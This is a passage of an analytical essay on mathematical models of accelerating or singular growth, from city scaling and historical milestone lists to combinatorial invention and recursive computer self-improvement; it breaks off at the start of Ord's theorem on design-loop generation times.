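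Large cities grew faster in the early stages of urbanisation. In less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people outgrew the national average by about 7%. In more urbanised countries they grew no faster than average, and in both the United States and South Korea the advantage of large cities largely disappeared over time. Under the growth equation, the gap should instead widen as cities get larger. Musso and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest slower migration from the countryside as one possible cause. If so, the equation leaves out a limit on growth, because cities can't keep drawing in people once most of the country already lives in them.

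Rising costs are another candidate. Bettencourt and colleagues assume that upkeep per person stays constant, though their own data show housing costs rising with city size. Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, lets total costs follow a power law too, CN^c, with C a constant. If c is larger than b, costs eventually overtake benefits, even though benefits per person never stop rising. Sarkar compares cities of different sizes and doesn't model growth over time, but the same costs can replace RN in the growth equation:

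dN/dt = (Y₀N^b − CN^c)/E

Population then levels off at K = (Y₀/C)^(1/(c−b)), where costs equal benefits. The hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000 is the special case b = 2 and c = 3.

Sarkar's data from 102 Australian urban areas suggest that c could be larger than b, because average rent and commuting distance rise faster with city size than average employee income does. However, the difference between the exponents for total rent and total income is not statistically clear, and the rent tenants pay is income to their landlords. Whether Australian cities have a ceiling of this kind therefore depends on which costs are included and who bears them.

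## Lists of historical milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

The theory of city growth predicts that major innovations must come at ever shorter intervals. Some authors have tried to measure such intervals directly by listing the most important events in the history of the universe, life and humanity. The gaps between those events shrink from billions of years to decades, and curves fitted to two such lists go to infinity in 2027 and 2029. Different authors have concluded from the same data that change will keep accelerating, is starting to slow, or has already peaked. The acceleration may also be partly due to how people remember the past.

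### From dates to a rate of change

The rate of change is the inverse of the time between two successive milestones. If 50 years separate them, the rate is one-fiftieth of a milestone per year, or two per century. The table gives this rate for part of a list of 28 milestones by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Milestones per century |
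|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 0.0000002 |
| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 0.0004 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.04 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.3 |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.8 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 2.2 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown | unknown |

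In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis combined thirteen sets of milestones. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a museum timeline, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one that Modis had drawn up with a colleague. Where events clustered, he used their average date. Ray Kurzweil reprinted the combined list, without the Big Bang, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

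Modis uses the inverted gap as a measure of complexity. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, with importance I, then the complexity added is

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔT is the gap. This assumption makes the first orangutans as important as the Industrial Revolution. It is also hard to check, because the gap that the formula uses to calculate complexity is already part of the definition of importance.

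The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in 2003 without knowing about Modis's. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

### Turning point, acceleration or peak

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to the rate of change y in each list:

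y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list

y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

A constant near 2 means that each gap uses up about half of the time left before t_c. Each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. In these formulas the rate of change follows a hyperbola, whereas in von Foerster's formula the population itself did. The number of milestones also becomes infinite at t_c, but it grows only logarithmically as the remaining time shrinks.

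Korotayev does not expect the acceleration to continue up to t_c. World population followed a hyperbola with almost the same critical time until the early 1970s. He thinks the general pace of change also began to slow some decades before t_c, and he interprets the fitted singularity as a sign of an inflection point.

The dates are less certain than the close fit suggests. Panov had already calculated a critical time of 2004 from his own list by assuming that each phase of history was shorter than the last by the same factor, about 2.67. His date differs by 23 years from the one the other method gives for the same list, although that method's dates for the two lists are only two years apart.

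Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue and puts the singularity in 2045. He calls the trend exponential, but Korotayev shows that the milestones follow a hyperbola much more closely. Kurzweil's forecast depends mainly on the growth of information technology, for which he has separate equations, and he doesn't derive his date from the milestones. When Kevin Drum extended the line on one of Kurzweil's milestone charts, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

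Modis fits a logistic to the accumulated complexity, so the complexity added by each milestone follows a bell curve. In 2002 he concluded that complexity had already reached its maximum rate of growth, citing the quality of the fits and "common sense". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his cumulative data could be either the first half of a logistic or the approach to a singularity. It is similarly hard to tell a hyperbola with a high ceiling from the approach to a singularity.

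### The entropy argument

Modis also has an argument from physics for the bell curve. Entropy, which is roughly the amount of disorder in a system, rises in a closed system until it reaches a maximum. Complexity, in his sense of how hard the system is to describe, rises and then falls. A cup of coffee with cream on top is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture after stirring, but the swirls in between are not. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, proposes that complexity C is the rate at which entropy S grows:

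C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve that peaks at the inflection point.

The coffee cup example makes an eventual decline in complexity plausible, but it gives no reason to put the peak near the year 2000, so that date has to come from the milestones. The decline is certain only in a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. Modis (2025) also concedes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that the formula doesn't hold rigorously in general, because it would give any system in equilibrium zero complexity.

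### Five milestones due and none counted

Modis tested his logistic curve against an accelerating alternative by comparing their forecasts for milestones after the internet, which he dates to 1995. The last column of the table adds the dates implied by Korotayev's hyperbola for the Modis–Kurzweil list.

| Milestone | Modis's logistic | Modis's exponential | Hyperbola with t_c = 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
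| 29 | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

If the exponential were right, five milestones would have occurred by 2021. Modis counted none, because he had seen many small innovations but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He concluded that the logistic still held and that the next two milestones were due around 2033 and 2078.

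The test is stricter than the word "exponential" suggests, because Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the curve implies infinitely many milestones by about 2021. If his count is right, it rules out that blow-up. The same count is weaker evidence against Korotayev's hyperbola, which also accelerates but implied only two new milestones by 2021.

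The two curves also fit the older data about equally well. They differ visibly only at the last point, the 45 years between the cluster around 1950 and the internet, where the exponential predicts a shorter gap. One interval between two averaged dates therefore strongly influences whether the forecast is a blow-up or a long decline.

The forecasts don't specify the milestones, but Modis suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078. He also mentions two future milestones that Boyer had proposed without dates: humans devastating other species and the environment, and humans disappearing.

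### Artificial intelligence joins the list

Modis himself chooses the milestones used in his test, and he has since revised the list. In 2025 he added a milestone for 2023, combining artificial intelligence, big data and social media, which he considers comparable in importance to the internet. The new list has 14 entries, starting with the domestication of fire. Its sources include 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested one or two additions each.

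If AI qualifies as a milestone, it came 28 years after the internet. The logistic predicted a gap of 38 years, Korotayev's hyperbola about 17 and the exponential 14. The logistic was therefore 10 years too long and the hyperbola about 11 years too short. A compiler who counted social media separately, and perhaps smartphones or gene editing too, would have found shorter gaps and favoured the hyperbola. Modis recalls that someone once told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, but his list now includes social media as part of the 2023 milestone.

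Modis refitted his bell curve and now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he still places AI at the end of complexity's maximum. But the gaps between milestones in his 2025 list have never lengthened. The last five are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so by his own measure the rate of change was still rising in 2023. The gaps are shrinking more slowly than before, which gives the logistic some support, but the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. If another milestone of equal importance arrives before 2051, the gap will have shrunk again.

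Modis finds further support in world population. In his logistic fit, the yearly increase in population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity. A newborn needs roughly that long to grow up and contribute. This could plausibly explain slower innovation, but the lag depends on where he puts the peak in complexity, so it can't independently confirm that date.

### How memory can produce a hyperbola

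People remember recent events better than distant ones. If important events have always happened at a steady rate, and the chance of an event being listed halves whenever its age doubles, then the number of listed events per year is proportional to 1/a, where a is their age. Every doubling of age therefore contributes the same number of entries.

The table shows the simplest case, in which two imaginary compilers, one working in 1500 and one in 2000, each list one event for every doubling of age.

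| Age of event (years) | Date for compiler in 1500 | Date for compiler in 2000 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100 BCE | 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 700 | 1200 | 400 |
| 400 | 1100 | 1600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1300 | 1800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1450 | 1950 | 25 |

Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. For a compiler working in year T, an event in year t has the age T − t, so the inverted gap is

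y = 2/(T − t)

This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the compiler's own date as the critical time. A compiler in 1500 finds that the rate of milestones is about to diverge in 1500, and one in 2000 finds the same for 2000. If both allot one entry to each doubling of age, they get this result whether or not history was steady, because they fill the same slots whatever happened.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a rule in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007). He wrote that societies may give the same amount of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past, which would explain why people have always predicted an imminent end. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he imagines a historian in 1525 who considers European printing, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving,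 history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber has nevertheless compiled his own list, which converges around 2040.

The fitted critical times of 2027 and 2029 are close to the dates of the lists but don't match them. This gap is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because only the most recent milestones can distinguish a critical time of 2000 from one of 2029. For the invention of agriculture, about 11,000 years ago, moving the critical time from 2000 to 2029 changes the predicted rate by only about a quarter of one per cent. A compiler who is slow to recognise the latest milestones would also push the fitted date into the future.

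The close fit is not strong evidence either. In Modis's list of 28 milestones, every gap but the last is between 35% and 75% of the age of the milestone that begins it. This is considerable scatter, but the rates span eight powers of ten, so on a logarithmic scale a hyperbola still accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Almost any list of two or three dozen events spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from billions of years ago to the present will give a similar result.

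Grouping events into clusters can strengthen the effect. In his 2025 paper, Modis sorts 128 events into time bins that get geometrically longer towards the past and takes the peaks as his milestones. These bins merge early events that lie thousands of years apart but keep recent ones separate. This biases the results towards gaps proportional to age, the pattern he wants to test.

Modis raised the memory objection against his own work in 2012, although he says the book's editor vehemently objected. In the 2025 paper, he answers that people would not forget a handful of supremely important events, especially those since the Renaissance, the period that mostly determines his bell curve. This is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting, but he still has to choose how finely to divide the past. He lists the Renaissance, printing and the scientific method as one entry, although they extend over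 two centuries, while he gives nuclear energy and the internet separate entries less than fifty years apart.

### Whether independent lists settle the matter

Korotayev had serious doubts about how the milestones were selected and dated, but he began to take the lists seriously when two compiled independently, by Modis and Panov, gave nearly the same curve. The two lists had no source in common, and 18 of Panov's 30 sources were works by Russian scientists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and the two sets correspond only loosely.

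This agreement makes it unlikely that either compiler chose events to fit a curve. But it could still reflect a shared habit of memory, because both men looked back from almost the same year. Schmidhuber similarly objects that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary. The differences between the lists even favour the memory explanation somewhat, because if different events give the same curve, the curve may come from how people space out the past when they summarise it.

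Some claims overstate how closely calculations of the singularity's date agree. Nazaretyan (2017) reports in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that independent Australian, Russian and American calculations all place it in the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev replies that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, never calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil made no formal extrapolation, and that Panov's result was 2004.

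Korotayev also connects the milestones to population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions in the human part of Panov's list, while the gaps shrank by a similar factor. Korotayev concludes that both curves belong to one process. But if population in year t is proportional to 1/(2027 − t), it will grow by a constant factor between the dates in any series whose distance to 2027 shrinks by that same factor. The match therefore follows from the two curves having the same critical time, and that could be a coincidence. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), which fits a model of combined inventions to the milestones, also rejects the idea that one process produced both hyperbolas.

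Lists from other centuries would be a better test than more lists from around 2000. If chronologies written in 1700 and 1850 gave critical times shortly after they were written, memory would explain the pattern. If they gave dates in the 2020s, the acceleration would be much harder to dismiss. The closest thing to such a test is a 1909 calculation by the American historian Henry Adams, who used a different method. According to Korotayev, one version put the singularity in 1921, twelve years after Adams wrote, and the other in 2025.

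## Invention as the combination of earlier inventions

A list of milestone dates doesn't explain why one innovation should bring the next one closer. One possible reason is that inventors make new things mostly by combining existing ones. A light bulb combines electricity, a filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb, and once it exists, it can become part of a headlight or a desk lamp. *Scientific Creativity*, a review of research on the subject, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that every one of them arose from a combination.

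If new inventions are combinations of earlier ones, the number of possible inventions rises far faster than the number of actual ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, or 1,013 combinations of two or more. A hundred can form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 combinations. Whether this leads to a blow-up depends on how many of the combinations people can find, test and use.

### The TAP equation

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple model of this process. TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, which is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything that is one step away from what already exists. If M things exist now, the number after one more step is

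M_next = (1 − μ)M + Σ α_i·C(M, i), summed over i from 2 to M

Here μ is the share of existing things that disappear or become obsolete in each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and α_i is the share of those combinations that succeed. Larger combinations are harder to make work, so α_i normally falls as i rises. In the simplest case, α is the same for every size and nothing disappears:

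M_next = M + α(2^M − M − 1)

If every combination succeeds (α = 1), two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 1.7 × 10^38. With α = 0.01, the first step adds 0.01 × (4 − 2 − 1) = 0.01 of a thing, and the total barely grows for a very long time.

| Step | Number of things M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.01 |
| 53 | 3.03 |
| 69 | 4.1 |
| 75 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 8.1 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26 |
| 83 | about 730,000 |
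| 84 | a number with more than 200,000 digits |

The number of things, M, takes 53 steps to grow from two to three, but 31 steps later it is too large to write out. Each new thing can be added to every existing combination, which at least doubles the number of possible combinations and so at least halves the wait for the next thing. If time advances in fixed steps, M is still finite after any number of them, but in continuous time the shrinking waits add up to a finite total, so M becomes infinite in a finite time.

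Obsolescence doesn't make the stock level off in this model. Starting from two things with α = 0.01, the stock dwindles to nothing if the obsolescence rate μ is above 0.005 and explodes if it is below. Cortês and colleagues found that even μ = 0.00499 only delays the explosion until about step 500.

Cortês and colleagues also tried a version in which people can improve single things as well as combine them. If improvements add 1% per step and only one combination in a million succeeds, growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps and then explodes. At step 180, combinations still account for less than 4% of the growth. They conclude that nobody could predict the timing of such a blow-up until it had begun. That is true within the model, but it also means that a long record of steady exponential growth is not evidence for or against the model.

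### Pairs or all combinations

Bellina and colleagues show that the shape of the curve depends on which combinations count. If only pairs matter, their number is roughly N²/2, and growth follows the familiar hyperbola:

dN/dt = νN²

where ν is a constant. They use this equation for world population. If combinations of every size matter and α_i = α^i, the sum is close to an exponential, so the number of milestones M follows

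dM/dt = ν·e^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α)

Let y be the rate dM/dt. Differentiating once more gives dy/dt = βy², so the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola and their number rises only logarithmically, as in the lists of Modis and Panov. The fitted constants give these curves:

| Record | Fitted curve | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 1000–2020 | N = 498 billion/(2084 − t) | 2084 |
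| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | y = 1.95/(2058 − t) | 2058 |
| Panov's milestones | y = 1.64/(2016 − t) | 2016 |

Korotayev's dates for the same two lists were 2029 and 2027, so a different fitting method moved one date 29 years later and the other 11 years earlier, into the past.

The population curve is worse than von Foerster's. Bellina and colleagues made it pass through the actual population in 2020, long after hyperbolic growth had ended, so it gives 4.0 billion people for 1960 instead of 3.0 billion. They also say its forecast of about 120 million additional people a year matches the real increase after 2020, but that increase averaged 75 million. A similar fit to world output diverges in 2048, but it starts from a 2018 output of $3,400 trillion, roughly thirty times the usual estimates, so that date deserves little weight.

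The proposed mechanisms are also weaker than the mathematics. Bellina and colleagues justify the N² term by noting that reproduction takes two people. But the number of births depends on the number of actual couples, not the number of possible pairs. People in a country of 100 million do not have a hundred times as many children each as people in a country of one million. Kremer's argument that more people have more ideas is a much more plausible basis for the same equation. The milestones include the formation of the Milky Way and the first flowering plants, and it is hard to see how these could be components of a later invention such as writing.

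### Two centuries of American patents

Patents allow a more direct test, because examiners label each one with codes for the technologies that make it new. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied American patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had a single code, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

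About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and this proportion hardly changed in almost two hundred years. New codes became much rarer relative to patents after about 1870. Invention therefore continued mainly by recombining known technologies, as the theory predicts.

But the growing number of possible combinations did not make patenting explode. The roughly 161,000 codes can form 13 billion pairs, over a thousand times the number of patents granted by 2010, and larger combinations are far more numerous. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors reuse some combinations heavily and never try most others, rather than searching at random. About half of recent patents with several codes stay within one broad class of technology.

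Bellina and colleagues explain the lack of a blow-up by treating codes, and not patents, as the components. If T is the number of codes and P the number of patents, then

dP/dT = e^(βT), with β = 0.0000418

The number of patents doubles with every 16,600 additional codes, and at the 2020 total, each new code corresponds to about 820 additional patents. The number of codes grew linearly until 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially.

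This result shows that combination alone doesn't produce a blow-up. The products must also become new components, at a rate that rises with their number. In the TAP equation they do so automatically. In the patent model, the linear growth of codes comes from the data and isn't derived from the equation.

The papers also disagree about that growth. Youn and colleagues say the number of codes reached about 150,000 in the late nineteenth century, but linear growth until 1980 implies a much later date. If the earlier date is right, the formula gives an increase in patents of at most about 60% since then, whereas patents increased more than tenfold.

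A shorter stretch of the same record can look hyperbolic. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, fitted the total number of American patents after 1980 and got a critical time of 2027. On their curve, the total more than doubles between 2010 and 2020, but the actual total rose by less than 40%. The journal version, published two years later, leaves out this fit.

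### Old inventions that fall out of use

The published version, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, asks what happens if inventors gradually stop using old inventions. The age of an invention here is the number of inventions made since, not a number of years. Suppose each new invention combines k earlier ones, and the chance of using an old one falls with its age as age^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of all N existing inventions gives

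dN/dt = [μ/(1 − γ)^k]·N^((1−γ)k)

where μ is now a constant for how readily inventions combine. The returns exponent r is (1 − γ)k, so the number of inventions blows up only if

k > 1/(1 − γ)

If inventions combine in pairs, growth blows up in finite time only when γ, the exponent that sets how fast an invention loses usefulness as later ones appear, is below one half. At exactly one half, an invention with 100 successors is half as useful as one with 25, and growth is exponential. Above one half, inventions age faster and growth is slower than exponential, though it never stops.

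If usefulness instead falls exponentially with age, as e^(−γ·age), there is no blow-up for any k:

dN/dt = R(1 − e^(−γN))^k

While N is small, the bracket is close to γN and growth is hyperbolic for k ≥ 2. Once N is large, the bracket is close to 1 and inventions arrive at a constant rate R. By then, most old inventions are in what Solé and colleagues call a "black hole", from which nobody retrieves them, so only a fixed number of recent inventions are available to combine.

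One of their examples has k = 2, γ = 0.000002, R = 200,000 and 5,000 inventions at the start. If a unit of time is a year, the early hyperbola diverges in year 250. The full equation gives a total of about 144,000 inventions by that year and 2 million twenty years later, when the number of new inventions per year is close to its maximum of 200,000. As with the capped hyperbola, the critical time is close to the real break, but the total number of inventions never saturates here because only the rate of invention has a ceiling.

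Patents give mixed evidence on whether inventions age. Of all the codes in the American patent system, 89% appeared on patents filed after 2000, and 99% have never gone unused for more than seven years, so broad technological capabilities seem to last. But Youn and colleagues note that patents cite older patents less often, so individual inventions may not last. The model concerns individual inventions, so the citations are probably the better guide, but they don't show whether the decline is fast enough to prevent a blow-up.

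### Too many combinations to test

Even if old inventions remain useful, somebody has to find out which combinations work. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this is the main limit on growth, because people are less short of potential new ideas than of the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the argument with numbers. An economy starts with 100 ideas and tests every new pair, and 1% of the pairs are useful. Each test costs $1 million, and the economy can spend $21 trillion, the entire output of the United States in 2020, on testing.

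| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing all, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 7% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 730% |

Through round 5, the supply of ideas limits progress, and progress accelerates. In round 6, the economy can test at most 21 million of the 153 million pairs, and from then on only the testing budget limits progress. If each useful idea adds a fixed amount to income, and a constant share of income goes into testing, growth becomes exponential.

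That outcome depends on the cost of a test and the share of successes staying constant. Growth can stop if combinations become harder to develop as ideas accumulate, and the blow-up can return if they become easier. Weitzman's limit therefore prevents a blow-up only as long as the capacity for testing doesn't improve too quickly as ideas accumulate. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) consider whether artificial intelligence could provide that improvement. They expect it to help for a while, but think the possibilities would eventually outgrow any machine's ability to search them. Just 266 ideas have as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. However, this only rules out checking every combination, and a good inventor, human or artificial, can ignore most of them.

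In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) derives exponential growth without assuming a limit on how many combinations can be tested. Combinations differ in quality, and only the best one found so far matters. If quality follows a bell curve, outstanding combinations are extremely rare, so the best of n combinations improves only as the square root of log n. M components allow about 2^M combinations, so the best one improves as the square root of M. Doubling the components from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of combinations by about 10^30 but makes the best one only about 40% better.

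Productivity then grows exponentially if the number of components does. But Jones in effect assumes that inventors can sort through all the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every combination required a paid test, as in Weitzman's model, the number of tests would outgrow any exponentially growing budget, and progress would slow.

### A mechanism without an outside limit

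Combining earlier inventions provides a mechanism for hyperbolic growth, which a fitted curve alone does not. But the same approach can also produce logarithmic or exponential growth, depending on which combinations count and whether their products become components. Bellina and colleagues chose the version of the equation for each record already knowing the record's shape, so the good match in shape is weak evidence that combination produced it. Independent measurements of how often combinations of each size succeed would provide a much stronger test.

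They also state that their models contain no external limits, such as scarce resources, so the models cannot predict when growth will slow. They consider the critical time practically unrelated to any slowdown. World population data support this view, since the growth rate peaked in 1963, 121 years before the critical time in their fit.

Ageing and the cost of testing add limits to the equations, but nobody has measured either well enough to calculate a date. Cortês and colleagues suggest a "logistic TAP" equation, in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations people can try, but they leave it for future work.

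## Computers that speed up the design of computers

Human inventors can try only a limited number of combinations, but machines might take over some of the inventing. Computer design is a natural place to start, because a faster computer that does research could help produce an even faster one. From the 1980s onwards, several computer scientists wrote equations for this loop, and most of the equations have solutions that blow up. Ord argues that such equations leave out the time each cycle takes, and that including it makes a blow-up much harder to get.

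### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The idea comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff was one of the founders of AI research. Ord gives a simplified version, in which computers do all the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines doing the research are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on:

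2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This sum assumes that research speeds up in exact proportion to the computers and that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took 50% more research than the last, the total would be eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much as the last, every doubling would last two years and growth would be exponential. The sum also assumes that no part of the work takes a fixed time. If building and testing added three months to every doubling, the total would be infinite, and speed would end up doubling about every three months. Finally, the sum assumes that there is no physical limit to the speed of computers and that somebody keeps paying for new ones.

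Solomonoff's own model is slower, because the artificial researchers have to be bought. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machines:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

With c fixed at 1, computing costs halve every four years, which makes A equal to 0.173. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Combining the equations gives

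dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the solution blow up in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gives critical times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, though solving the equation gives values about 1 or 2% lower. Cutting the budget R by a factor of a hundred delays the blow-up by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from that point gives R = 0.1 and a critical time about 11 years later. Solomonoff thought the equations would fail at that time, mainly because they depend on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but thought the scientific community could grow at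 least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec left out the budget. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do. If computers produce all the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, V follows a hyperbola. In the version he considers most realistic, both contribute:

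dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives dV/dt = V(1 + V)

Yakovenko uses the same equation for population. Growth is exponential at first and hyperbolic later. Once computers contribute as much as people (V = 1), the solution reaches infinity after one more doubling time, as measured in the early exponential phase. That would be two years if chips had been doubling in speed every two years.

Hal Finney objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power. Hanson's mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes him as expecting diminishing returns and losses from coordinating so many machines. These effects would delay the blow-up but needn't prevent it. If knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, dV/dt would be V^1.5, and V would still diverge in finite time.

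Moravec himself thought that computing speed (V) might rise more slowly than e^W, where W is knowledge, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He found that a singularity still occurs if V = W², for example if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If V = W, growth is only exponential. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) examines the cases in between and arrives at the familiar rule that any exponent above 1 is enough for a singularity.

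### Kurzweil's logarithm and the record of computing

In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge in 2003, Kurzweil argued instead for growth proportional to W log W, which produces the double exponential described earlier. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives two reasons. The first is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The second is that a network with n members is worth about n log n, because each member gains only a little when the network grows.

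The first reason also counts against Kurzweil's own curve. His formula for computing power gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100, which may be as hard to reconcile with finite resources as a curve that diverges. The second reason assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to the value of a network, but the appendix offers no evidence for this.

Kurzweil also cites data, saying that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Other estimates give slower growth. Solomonoff assumed a doubling time of four years in 1985, and Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) has computing power doubling roughly every two years for half a century. These two estimates differ by about two years, as much as the change in doubling time that Kurzweil reports.

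Kurzweil's formula forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. The table uses Kurzweil's curve for the earlier values.

| Period | Basis | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
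| 1985–2000 | Kurzweil's curve | 16 months |
| 2000–2022 | Kurzweil's forecast | 13 months |
| 2000–2022 | Graphics card, 32-bit operations | 19 months |
| 2000–2022 | Graphics card, 8-bit operations | 16 months |

So the doubling time has either lengthened a little or stayed about the same. This comparison overstates recent progress, since graphics cards are fast only at work that splits into many parallel parts. The clock speeds of ordinary processors, which had risen for decades, levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated.

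This is good evidence against Kurzweil's accelerating trend, but weaker evidence against Moravec's loop. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people have still done most of the research. In Moravec's mixed equation, when computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the doubling time is only 9% shorter than before, even though computing power reaches infinity after just three and a half more of the old doubling times. A more serious problem for the loop is that, as Ord notes, sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers and money.

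### Why a loop of fixed length cannot blow up

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system may find a better chip design or training method, but nothing speeds up until someone has built it and put it to use. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Let A_n be capability after n loops. One more loop gives

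A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every loop takes a year, only ten loops fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, no matter how fast f grows. The same holds if the loops vary in length but never become shorter than some minimum.

If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it blows up after exactly one year. If the improvement instead arrives in steps, at the end of each one-year design loop, capability has only doubled by then.

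| Year | Capability | Doubling time during the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 1.1 months |
| 6 | 10.7 trillion | 17 days |

The doubling time in the last column is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in one loop. It falls towards zero, but there is no blow-up because the generation time never changes. The doubling time takes a whole year to halve, however many doublings that year contains, whereas on a hyperbola it shrinks by the same factor with every doubling. Anyone who tracked only doubling times might still conclude that a blow-up was close.

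### Ord's theorem

A blow-up is possible if the loops themselves get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth loop and ΔA_n the gain it brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

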